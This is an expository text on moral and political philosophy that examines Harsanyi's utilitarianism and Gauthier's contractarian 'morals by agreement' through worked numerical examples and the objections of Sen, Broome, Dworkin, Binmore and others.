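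Even if Sen is right, the theorem connects how we should treat risk with how we should treat inequality. With the square-root scale, it is better for one person to have 5 units of welfare for certain than to toss a coin for 10 or nothing, and better for two people to have 5 each than for one to have 10 and the other nothing. If we accept Harsanyi's premises and impartiality, we can't be cautious about risks within a life and indifferent to inequality between lives. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out, a utilitarian could complete Harsanyi's argument by showing that we should be neutral about risks to our welfare.

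Harsanyi thought that utilities already measure what matters. He imagines a man who pays $5 for a one in 1,000 chance of $1,000. The ticket is worth only $1 on average, but his buying it implies that winning is at least 1,000 times as important to him as keeping his $5, perhaps because he badly needs a deposit for a car. Similarly, if someone risks her life escaping from a country that won't let her go to university, we can infer that education is very important to her. These explanations are plausible, but the man may just enjoy lotteries, and the woman may be unusually brave.

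Greaves defends Harsanyi with the idea, which Broome has also explored, that welfare may have no natural units until we choose some. She compares the word "welfare" to "mass" in Newton's physics. Newtonians believed that an object's mass stays the same at any speed and that its momentum is its mass times its velocity. According to relativity, no single quantity has both properties. Physicists could choose whether "mass" would mean *rest mass*, which doesn't depend on speed, or *relativistic mass*, which does. If "welfare" was similarly indefinite before decision theory, Harsanyi was entitled to give it a more exact meaning, and with that meaning he defended a (weighted) form of utilitarianism.

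In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) considers a related defence by Broome and Mathias Risse. He grants that it identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but still doesn't think it gives the normative support that Harsanyi needs.

Greaves's reply seems right if welfare has no natural units. Sen and Harsanyi could then agree about which outcomes are better and disagree only about whether to call the theory utilitarian. But the square-root example assumed that two people had five units each. If there are such units, perhaps because welfare is pleasure and pleasure has a natural scale, then whether utility measures welfare is a real question that Harsanyi hasn't answered.

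### Malice and envy

To add up preferences, we need to know which ones to include. Suppose ten people want to see an unpopular neighbour publicly humiliated. If each gains 1 unit of utility from it and the neighbour loses 8, the total rises by 2, so humiliating him seems good.

Harsanyi avoids this conclusion by leaving out "antisocial" preferences, including sadism, envy, resentment and malice. Correcting people's mistakes wouldn't remove these preferences, because a malicious person may be well informed. Harsanyi argues that our moral obligations to other people come from goodwill towards them, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person could oblige us to help him hurt another out of spite. Malicious people still belong to the moral community, but their hostile preferences don't count. Without the ten malicious preferences, the humiliation has a value of −8.

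Harsanyi leaves out sadistic preferences, but he cites J. J. C. Smart as a utilitarian who disagrees. If pleasure is good in itself, a sadist's pleasure is good too, although the suffering that causes it will usually outweigh it. Harsanyi can exclude it more easily because his theory is about satisfying preferences, so he can ask which preferences give *us* a reason to help.

### Counting one person's welfare twice

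Harsanyi's argument from goodwill doesn't justify leaving out kind preferences. If Ann wants Ben to recover from an illness, goodwill towards Ann gives us a further reason to help him. But in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi says that we should leave *all* external preferences out of the social total, which requires a different argument.

Suppose a doctor has one dose of medicine. It would raise Ben's welfare by 5 or Carol's by 8. Ben and his partner, Ann, each care as much about the other's welfare as about their own. Carol has nobody close to her.

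| | Ann's utility | Ben's utility | Carol's utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat Ben | +5 | +5 | 0 | +10 |
| Treat Carol | 0 | 0 | +8 | +8 |

If we add up utilities, the doctor should treat Ben, even though Carol would benefit more. Ben's 5 units appear once in his own utility and again in Ann's. Treating Ann would have the same effect in reverse, since Ben's utility would include her recovery. Carol's welfare counts only once because nobody loves her. (Ann's concern needn't be as strong as this to change the result. If she gives Ben's welfare more than 60 per cent of the weight she gives her own, the total for treating him is more than 8.)

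*Utility, informed preference, or happiness* (1999) makes this objection to Harsanyi's use of informed preferences, and distinguishes two effects of caring about someone. If Ann will be happier when Ben recovers, her happiness is an additional benefit that we should count. If her relief is worth 2, treating Ben is worth 7 altogether, which is still less than 8. But if she also wants him to recover for his own sake, counting that preference counts his welfare twice.

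The paper concludes that we should add up happiness instead of informed preferences. That seems too strong, because we could leave out Ann's concern for Ben and still count her preferences about her own life, including those that don't aim at happiness. For instance, Freud's preference for thinking clearly was about his own life, so counting it wouldn't count anyone else's welfare twice.

### Dworkin and Goodin

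Ronald Dworkin made external preferences a well-known problem in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He imagines a town deciding between a swimming pool and a theatre. Some people who don't swim want the pool anyway, because they admire athletes or disapprove of the theatre. Dworkin argues that if we count these preferences, the swimmers benefit from other people's preferences as well as their own, and how much the theatregoers get depends partly on what others think of them. He thinks this violates their right to be treated as equals. This argument applies to both kind and hostile preferences, whereas Harsanyi needs separate arguments for malice and love.

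The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied in 1979 that this isn't double counting. A non-swimmer who supports the pool has one preference, and we count it once. If we ignore it, we are treating *him* as less than equal. Whether Hart is right seems to depend on what we are adding up. If the total measures how many people support the pool, we should count the non-swimmers, as we would in an election. If it measures how much the pool will improve people's lives, counting them adds benefits that nobody receives.

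Dworkin also thought that we often can't separate the two kinds of preference in practice. A white student may say he wants white classmates for his own comfort, but he wouldn't feel uncomfortable if he didn't look down on black people. Dworkin concluded that we should give people rights that protect them when the total of everyone's preferences is likely to reflect such attitudes.

In *Laundering Preferences* (1986), the political theorist Robert Goodin calls this kind of protection an *output filter*, meaning that we count every preference but refuse to act on some of the results. An *input filter* removes objectionable preferences before we add anything up. Both would protect the neighbour from humiliation, but they can give different results. Suppose a town has two equally suitable sites for a rubbish dump, and most residents want it near a group of immigrants they despise. Nobody has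 a right not to live near a dump, so an output filter might let the town put it there out of malice. An input filter would leave the two sites equally good, and the town could toss a coin.

Goodin favours input filters, and he notes that people often launder their own preferences. Someone who has to defend her choice in public will look for reasons that others could accept, and may leave out her spite. Having to give public reasons creates a role for the views people hold as citizens, but a person can still hide her malice behind a respectable concern, such as traffic.

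### Where the exclusion comes from

None of this follows from the axioms of expected utility theory. A malicious person can rank every prospect without circularity and satisfy independence and continuity. The unanimity premise doesn't exclude malicious preferences either, and it can conflict with excluding them.

Two feuding neighbours each want the other to be harmed twice as much as they want to avoid the same harm themselves. A storm would destroy both their gardens, reducing each man's welfare by 1 unit. Each would lose 1 from his own damage and gain 2 from his enemy's, so both prefer the storm. If nobody else is affected, unanimity implies that the storm is better than fine weather. If we leave out malice, the storm makes both men worse off, so it is worse than fine weather.

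Harsanyi therefore can't keep the unanimity premise as he states it and also exclude malice. His premise is about personal preferences, which he says include some concern for other people. To make his theory consistent, we have to apply the premise to what each person would prefer if they cared only about their own life. The theorem still holds for these restricted preferences if they obey the axioms. But some people's restricted preferences may have gaps. A mother might be unable to say which of two jobs she would want if the choice made no difference to her children.

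The new premise also has a drawback. Harsanyi would exclude preferences about remote parts of the world, along with other external preferences. Suppose everyone wants a species of seabird to survive on an island no one will ever visit, and its survival would not affect anyone's life. Once we exclude these preferences, everyone is indifferent, so unanimity implies that it doesn't matter whether the birds survive. We could avoid this by counting the birds' own welfare, or by accepting that some things are good without being good for any person. But then the moral ranking would no longer depend only on what people prefer for themselves.

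So the exclusion adds two moral premises to the axioms: that spite gives us no reason to help, and that nobody's welfare should count for more because other people care about it. Both seem reasonable, but neither is weak, and Harsanyi presents his axioms as making only very weak philosophical assumptions.

### Putting yourself in someone else's place

To add Clara's utility to Dan's with equal weights, we need to compare them. Harsanyi thinks we make such comparisons all the time. If a family has one nut left at the end of a trip, someone has to decide who needs it most, and if they refused to compare, nobody would get it. We compare by imagining ourselves in another person's position, with their tastes, upbringing and values, and asking how satisfied we would be. For example, someone who hates fish should judge a fish lover's dinner by imagining eating it with the fish lover's tastes.

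This method relies on what Harsanyi calls the *similarity postulate*, the assumption that other people's basic reactions are much like ours once we have allowed for differences in taste, education and so on. We can't test this directly because we can't observe anyone else's feelings. Harsanyi answers that we rely on the same assumption when we believe that other people have feelings at all. He thinks that if we accept that a friend enjoys a good meal, it would be illogical to deny that she enjoys it about as much as we would in her place. This is a good reply to someone who thinks all comparisons are meaningless, but it is less helpful when we disagree about how much to allow for the differences between two people.

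Harsanyi also describes these comparisons as preferences. We ask whether we would rather have Clara's circumstances *and* attitudes or Dan's. Philosophers and economists call such a preference an *extended preference*. Extended preferences give everyone the same moral ranking only if they are the same for everyone. One might argue that they must be, because people's preferences differ only because their biology and experience differ. If the description of each life includes all of that biology and experience, it may seem that nothing remains to make two observers disagree.

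Broome objects that this confuses the causes of a preference with its objects. Suppose two observers compare a nun's life with a gambler's, and the description of each life includes the upbringing, attitudes and anything else that caused the person to want what she wants. Those causes are now part of what the observers are comparing, but the observers' own upbringings may still cause one of them to prefer the nun's life and the other the gambler's.

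Mongin agrees that Harsanyi never justified the assumption that extended preferences are uniform, and shows that without it each observer still adds up utilities, but with his own formula. Suppose a reform would raise Clara's utility by 0.2 and lower Dan's by 0.1, each on a scale from their worst outcome to their best. One observer thinks the distance from worst to best is as great in Dan's life as in Clara's, so the reform changes the total by 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Another thinks it is three times as great in Dan's life, so the reform changes the total by 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. Both observers accept Clara's and Dan's preferences about their own lives, and both imagine having an equal chance of being either person. As Hammond points out, we could even make one person a dictator by choosing scales that shrink everyone else's utilities almost to nothing.

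Hammond suggests finding the scale by letting the observer choose the chances of becoming each person. The trades she would accept, such as a slightly lower chance of being Clara for a higher chance of being Dan, would show what conversion rate she uses to compare their lives, but another observer might choose differently. *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons* develops another account based on extended preferences, and acknowledges that welfare economics has no agreed solution.

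Broome (1998), in *Extended preferences*, concludes that if our only information about people's welfare came from their preferences, we couldn't compare one person's welfare with another's. He thinks this is so implausible that we should reject the assumption. Harsanyi's own examples seem to support Broome. When we decide who should get the last nut, we usually ask who is hungriest, not whose life we would rather have, and we can tell who is hungriest from who has gone longest without food.

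## Morality as an agreement between people with given aims

Harsanyi needs to compare Clara's gain with Dan's loss, and it seems he can't do so from preferences alone. Contractarians try to avoid the comparison. They take people's aims as they are and ask which rules each person would have reason to accept, given that everyone else must accept them too. The approach goes back to Thomas Hobbes. Its best-known modern version is Gauthier's *Morals by agreement* (1986), which treats moral theory as part of the theory of rational choice.

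Harsanyi's impartial observer preferred a society with positions worth 10, 6 and 2 to one with three positions worth 5. The person who gets the 2 knows which position he has, and may not be consoled by the fact that he could have had another. The person who gets the 10 would object to the equal society, so the two would have to bargain. *The Incompleat Egoist* (Gauthier, 1983) uses a party to show how choosing under uncertainty differs from choosing when other people respond to us. In the first case, Jane wants to go only if Brian stays away, and Brian will be there unless his father needs him to deliver pizzas. Jane has to guess whether he will be there, but her decision can't affect what he does. In the second case, Brian will go only if he expects Jane to, so each must work out what the other will do, knowing that the other is doing the same. Harsanyi's observer is choosing under uncertainty,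 like Jane in the first case. Gauthier thinks we need morality because other people respond to us, so he derives it from a theory of bargaining.

### Words and choices that agree

Gauthier takes utility to measure how much things are worth to a person, but he rejects the view that a preference is only a pattern of choice. A *considered preference* shows both in what a person does and in her attitude, which she usually expresses in words. It must also rest on enough experience and reflection. Jack the smoker says he would rather quit but keeps buying cigarettes. Harsanyi would say that Jack really prefers to quit. On Gauthier's account, Jack has no considered preference between smoking and quitting until his words and actions agree.

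Ron, who asked for the useless medicine, does pass the test. He says he wants to recover and acts accordingly, so recovery has value for him, even though he is wrong about how to achieve it. The man who counts blades of grass could also pass, since the test doesn't require anyone's aims to be sensible or kind.

Value is also relative to each person. If Mary voted for Reagan and Harry for Carter, Gauthier would say that Reagan's victory had more value for Mary and less for Harry. The philosopher G. E. Moore thought that nothing could be good only relative to someone, and that whatever is good gives everyone a reason to promote it. Gauthier sets this view aside without trying to refute it, noting that if Moore were right, the standard theory of rational choice would fail along with egoism. If value is relative, nobody has a reason to increase everyone's total utility for its own sake, and a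 moral rule must offer something to each person separately.

### Sharing the evenings

People need rules when they would all do badly if each did what was best for herself. Suppose ten people can each pay $5 for a section of flood wall, and each section is worth $1 to each of the ten. If everyone pays, each gets $10 of protection for $5. But whatever the others do, someone who keeps her $5 loses only the $1 her own section would have been worth to her, so she is $4 better off. If they all reason this way, none of them will pay and they will have no wall.

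In this case the obvious agreement is for everyone to pay. Often there are many possible agreements, and people disagree about which is best. In 1955 the philosopher Richard Braithwaite published an example about Luke, a pianist, and Matthew, a trumpeter, who live on either side of a thin wall and have the same free hour to practice each evening. In a simplified version of his numbers, an evening when both play is worth 0 to each man, and an evening of playing alone is worth 1. An evening when only the other man plays is worth 0.5 to Luke but 0.25 to Matthew, who hates sitting idle almost as much as he hates the noise of both playing at once. If they can't agree, both will play every evening.

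Under Gauthier's rule, each man starts by claiming the best outcome he could have without leaving the other worse off than if there were no agreement. Here each can claim every evening. We then measure how much of his possible gain each man gives up:

relative concession = (claim − outcome) / (claim − no agreement),

with all three measured in his own utility. The rule, called *minimax relative concession*, selects the agreement that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible.

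| Matthew's evenings out of 10 | Luke's utility | Matthew's utility | Luke's concession | Matthew's concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.775 | 0.35 | 0.225 |

Matthew therefore plays on six evenings out of ten. We could multiply all his utilities by a hundred without changing the result, because the rule uses only the proportion of his own possible gain that he gives up. So we needn't know whether the music means more to Luke or to Matthew, but the rule also can't take such a difference into account. Luke might be preparing for an important audition while Matthew is just passing the time, and the utilities in the table could still be the same.

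Gauthier later changed his reasoning for the rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, he argued in 2013 that we should think of the parties as cooperators rather than bargainers. Cooperators think it irrational to pass up a benefit that someone could have at nobody else's expense. They choose the outcome that maximizes the smallest proportion of their possible gain that anyone receives, which he calls *maximin proportionate gain*. For Luke and Matthew the answer is still six evenings, since each then gets 0.7 of his possible gain, and any other division would give one of them less.

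### Why affection stays out

Gauthier assumes that the parties take no interest in one another's interests. Philosophers call this *mutual unconcern* or *non-tuism* (from the Latin for "you"). He doesn't think people are really like this, but he wants to give someone who doesn't care about others a reason to be moral, and he can't do that by appealing to her affections.

Gauthier also wants to protect people who do care about others from exploitation. Suppose Ann and Ben can free ten hours a week by organising their housework better, but neither gains any free time unless they agree on how to divide it. If each cares only about their own free time, the rule gives them five hours each. Now suppose that Ann values an hour for Ben half as much as an hour for herself, while Ben still cares only about his own hours. If Ann gets *a* hours, her utility is *a* + 0.5(10 − *a*), and her relative concession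 is (10 − *a*)/20. Ben's is *a*/10. These are equal when *a* is 3⅓, so Ann gets 3⅓ hours and Ben gets 6⅔. Because she cares about Ben's free time, Ann gets a third less than she would under the equal split. Gauthier wrote in 1984 that sociality "becomes a source of exploitation if it induces persons to acquiesce" in arrangements that would otherwise be costly to them.

Harsanyi left out Ann's concern for Ben for a different reason. When we included it in the sum of utilities, we counted Ben's welfare twice, and so gave him medicine that Carol, a stranger, needed more. Counting Ann's love in the bargain also benefits Ben, but there Ann is the one who loses. So Harsanyi's exclusion stops some people from counting for more than others, while Gauthier's stops people from using Ann's affection to get better terms from her.

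Their reasons for excluding malice differ too. Harsanyi thinks goodwill can't oblige us to help someone act out of spite. Gauthier objects that malice makes cooperation for mutual advantage impossible. The two feuding neighbours, for example, would agree to a storm but reject an improvement to both their gardens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that envy and spite are common, so excluding them means the theory applies to fewer real people.

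Donald Hubin made a similar objection about affection in 1991. Real people have to keep the agreement, and they may have no reason to keep one designed for people without their attachments. A father might reject rules that suit him well if they do nothing for his daughter. Susan Dimock replied in 1999 that letting people's affections shape the agreement exposes them to exploitation, especially women, since most cultures train girls to put others first.

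Dimock's worry seems justified, but it is awkward for Gauthier. Ann does well out of the unequal division by her own preferences, so calling it exploitation seems to rely on a view about what is fair to her. Gauthier could answer that we want to use the agreement to judge families and other institutions, and that we can't do so if we start with feelings those institutions produced. This answer explains why we should leave out feelings that come from a sexist upbringing, but not why we should leave out all affection.

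### When it pays to keep faith

After the ten neighbours have promised to pay for their wall, each is still $4 better off by not paying. Whether she could have a reason to keep her word is easier to see in the case of two people who have promised each other a favour. If both keep their promises, each gets 2/3, and if neither does, each gets 1/3. If only one keeps her promise, she gets 0 and the other gets 1. Whatever the other person does, breaking the promise is worth 1/3 more than keeping it.

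Gauthier argues that this overlooks how people treat someone they expect to cheat. Let us call someone an exploiter if she always does whatever is best for her given what she expects from others. A cooperator, or in his later term a *constrained maximiser*, keeps her promise if she expects the other person to keep theirs, and breaks it otherwise. If everyone could always tell cooperators from exploiters, two cooperators would get 2/3 each, and an exploiter would never get more than 1/3, because nobody would trust her. If nobody could tell them apart, exploiters would do better. Gauthier thinks people are in between, or *translucent*, which Koons (1994) explains as having a reasonably good chance of identifying how others make decisions.

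Suppose a fraction *r* of the population are cooperators. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and keep their promises with probability *p*. Otherwise both break them. When a cooperator meets an exploiter, the cooperator is fooled with probability *q*. On average, a cooperator gets

1/3 + [*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*]/3,

and an exploiter gets

1/3 + 2*rq*/3.

The cooperator does better when

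*p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*.

So the answer depends on how common cooperators are:

| Cooperators in the population | How many times larger *p* must be than *q* |
|---|---|
| 9 in 10 | more than 2.1 |
| 1 in 2 | more than 3 |
| 1 in 4 | more than 5 |
| 1 in 10 | more than 11 |

If half the population are cooperators, who recognise each other 60 per cent of the time (*p*) and are fooled by exploiters 10 per cent of the time (*q*), cooperators get an average payoff of about 0.42 and exploiters about 0.37. If *q* rises to 30 per cent, cooperators average 0.38 and exploiters 0.43. Even when almost everyone is a cooperator, *p* must be more than twice *q* for cooperators to do better than exploiters. Where cooperators are rare, they need to be excellent judges of character, so it is hard to see how cooperation could start among exploiters.

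Gauthier accepts that the benefits of being a cooperator depend on the facts, and adds that cooperators have good reason to get better at reading people. To the objection that it would be wiser to pretend to be a cooperator, he replies that pretending might not work or might be too much of a strain. That is true of most people but not of a gifted liar. In the example where cooperators average 0.42, someone who could fool half the cooperators she met would average 0.5, so Gauthier has given her no reason to become one.

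Another problem is that once the other person has done their favour, a cooperator who will never see them again gets 1 by breaking her promise and only 2/3 by keeping it. Gauthier thinks that if it was rational to become a cooperator, it is rational to act like one now, and he describes choosing to cooperate as the egoist's "last act as an egoist". But a person can benefit from having a disposition and still do worse by acting on it. Someone known for taking revenge however much it hurts her may be safer than other people, but if somebody harms her anyway, revenge may only make things worse.

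Jean Hampton similarly objected to Hobbes that whatever stops people cooperating before they make a contract will stop them complying with it afterwards. Gauthier answers that people can change how they choose, but Chiotis (2012), in *Morals by Convention*, objects that he doesn't explain how. Harsanyi's account of how means become ends may help explain this. Someone could keep her promises at first because it benefits her, and come to care about keeping them, as the engineering student came to love mathematics. But then she is acting on a moral motive she happened to acquire, and people who never acquired it could still ask why they should keep their word. Gauthier's 2013 view avoids the difficulty by making cooperation part of what it means to be rational, but a sceptic needn't accept that view of rationality.

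Agreements can also be harder to enforce in larger groups. People can refuse to deal one-on-one with a known cheat, but if nine people build a flood wall, they can't stop a tenth who didn't help from benefiting from it.

### Binmore's evolved fairness

The economist Ken Binmore thinks self-interested people can cooperate without changing how they choose, because they usually meet again. Take the same payoffs, and suppose that each player keeps faith until the other cheats, and never cooperates after that. A player who always keeps faith gets 2/3 in every round. A player who cheats gets 1 now and 1/3 in each later round. If the chance of another round is always *d*, keeping faith pays at least as well when

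(2/3)/(1 − *d*) ≥ 1 + (*d*/3)/(1 − *d*),

which is true when *d* is at least 1/2. So if there is always at least an even chance that they will meet again, neither gains by cheating.

The *folk theorem* of game theory generalises this result. When people interact repeatedly and care enough about the future, they can sustain a huge range of arrangements, some equal and others very unequal, because each person expects to lose by departing from them. They then need a way to settle on one arrangement, as drivers need to settle on one side of the road. Binmore (2006) claims that norms of fairness evolved for this purpose.

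In *The Origins of Fair Play*, Binmore (2007) thinks our sense of fairness grew out of bargains to share food. A hunter who shares when he is lucky can expect a meal when he isn't, so sharing insures him against hunger. People agreeing to share don't know who will be lucky, and in that way they resemble Harsanyi's observer.

To make such a bargain, people need to compare being one person with being another. In *Kitcher on Natural Morality*, Binmore draws on Harsanyi's theory of such comparisons, which he calls *empathetic preferences*. A person can have them without caring about anyone else. A card player may imagine holding her opponent's cards just to beat him. Mongin objected that Harsanyi gave no reason why everyone would make these comparisons in the same way. Binmore replies that people in the same society learn them from one another, and that cultural evolution gradually makes their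 comparisons alike.

These shared comparisons determine what people regard as an equal share. Suppose a village has nine spare portions of food, and everyone has learned to think that a chief needs two portions to be as well off as a farmer with one. The villagers will give the chief six and the farmer three, and think it fair. Another village might give them four and a half each. Binmore can explain why each village thinks its division is fair, but he doesn't think any standard outside all cultures makes one of them right.

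Seabright (2006) objects in *The evolution of fairness norms* that purely selfish hunter-gatherers would have had to watch one another closely enough to enforce cooperation, which makes it hard to explain why a sense of justice evolved. Binmore can reply that hunter-gatherers needed a sense of justice to choose between arrangements, not to enforce them. The economist Herbert Gintis makes a more damaging objection in *Behavioral ethics meets natural justice* (2006). He argues that with several players, the arrangements the folk theorem describes lack dynamic stability, so we can't assume a group would settle into one and stay there. He thinks evolution gave us emotions that make us care about others. If so, Binmore has left out some of the motives he needs to explain fairness.

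### People with nothing to offer

Hardin (2009) points out in *Bargaining for Justice* that Gauthier's theory of justice is partial because it covers only what people gain by working together. Under the theory, someone who can't add to that gain has no claim to a share of it. This seems to leave out animals and some severely disabled people, and perhaps many of the world's poorest.

Lawrence Becker replied in 2005 that most disabled people can contribute, or could if others made some adjustments, so it is often in everyone's interest to pay for those adjustments. For people who can't contribute, he proposed a form of insurance that would guarantee decent care to anyone who needed it. But suppose one person in a hundred already needs care costing $10,000 a year, and each of the other 99 has a 1 per cent chance of needing it. If all hundred join the scheme, the fair premium is $199. If the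 99 leave out the person who already needs care, it is $100, so selfish people who know their own state of health would leave her out.

Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis suggest that people who depend on carers contribute by trusting them, since agreements are easier to enforce where trust is widespread. This may be true, but it doesn't cover someone too ill to trust anyone. Andrew Cohen proposes that people who can bargain could protect those who can't. Bob, for example, might refuse to make an agreement with Jane unless she accepts duties to his dog, Rosko. This would work for creatures that somebody loves, but Bob could insist on it only if his affection for Rosko counted in the bargaining, and the assumption of mutual unconcern rules that out.

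### What the strong can ask for

Matthew gets more evenings than Luke because he minds the noise less, relative to not playing. If we think this has nothing to do with what he deserves, we may worry that Gauthier's rule turns bargaining power into morality. Rawls warned against principles that give "to each according to his threat advantage". Gauthier's rule limits the advantage that bargaining power gives. With the same numbers, it gives Matthew 18 evenings in 30, while the mathematician John Nash's solution to bargaining problems, which maximises the product of the two men's gains, would give him about 25.

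Gauthier also adapts a condition from John Locke, that nobody may start bargaining from a position he reached by making others worse off. Suppose a master offers to put away his whip if his slaves will go on working for him. Both sides would gain, since the slaves would avoid the pain of whipping and the master would avoid the effort. But once the whip is gone, the slaves have no reason to keep working. Gauthier concludes that an agreement based on coercion won't last, so even selfish people have reason to start from a fair position.

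This argument is persuasive only if the master gives up his power. If he can still use force, the slaves have a reason to comply, and he may do better than he would under fair terms. Charles Mills argued in *The Racial Contract* (1997) that white people have in effect agreed among themselves to dominate everyone else. A contractarian can reply that they lose the benefits of cooperating with the people they exclude. But that loss makes their agreement irrational only if they would gain more from cooperation than from domination, and sometimes they might not. If we condemn domination even then, we rely on a moral premise that doesn't come from the agreement.

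### Aims shaped by injustice

People can also bring to the agreement aims that an unjust society has given them. Jayamma, for example, seems to have accepted that the lighter work at the brick kiln was for men. Gauthier's rule gives her some protection because it measures her concessions against her own best outcome, so she doesn't lose by wanting things less intensely than other people do. But if she no longer wants the lighter work, she won't claim it, and going without it won't count as a concession. Mutual unconcern doesn't help either, since it removes her concern for others but doesn't raise her low hopes for herself.

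Gauthier could reply that Jayamma's preference isn't a considered one, because she has never had the chance to do the other work. This seems right, but it helps less with a woman who tries skilled work and dislikes it because her parents taught her that it was unsuitable for women. That woman has the experience Jayamma lacks, and her words and choices agree.

Some feminists nevertheless find the approach useful. Hampton defended a feminist form of contractarianism, and others have used the idea of a contract to identify preferences that people formed under oppression. We can ask, for example, whether a wife would accept the division of labour in her marriage if she and her husband felt no affection or duty towards each other. If she wouldn't, her husband may be taking advantage of her feelings.

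We could extend this test to her other aims. Gauthier already requires people to choose their principles as if their existing society had not yet formed, with their natural abilities but none of the advantages society has given them. We might similarly ask what the woman would have wanted if she had grown up under fair conditions. But many different upbringings are possible, and they could have led her to want different things. To choose among them, we would have to know which conditions are fair before the parties have agreed on anything.
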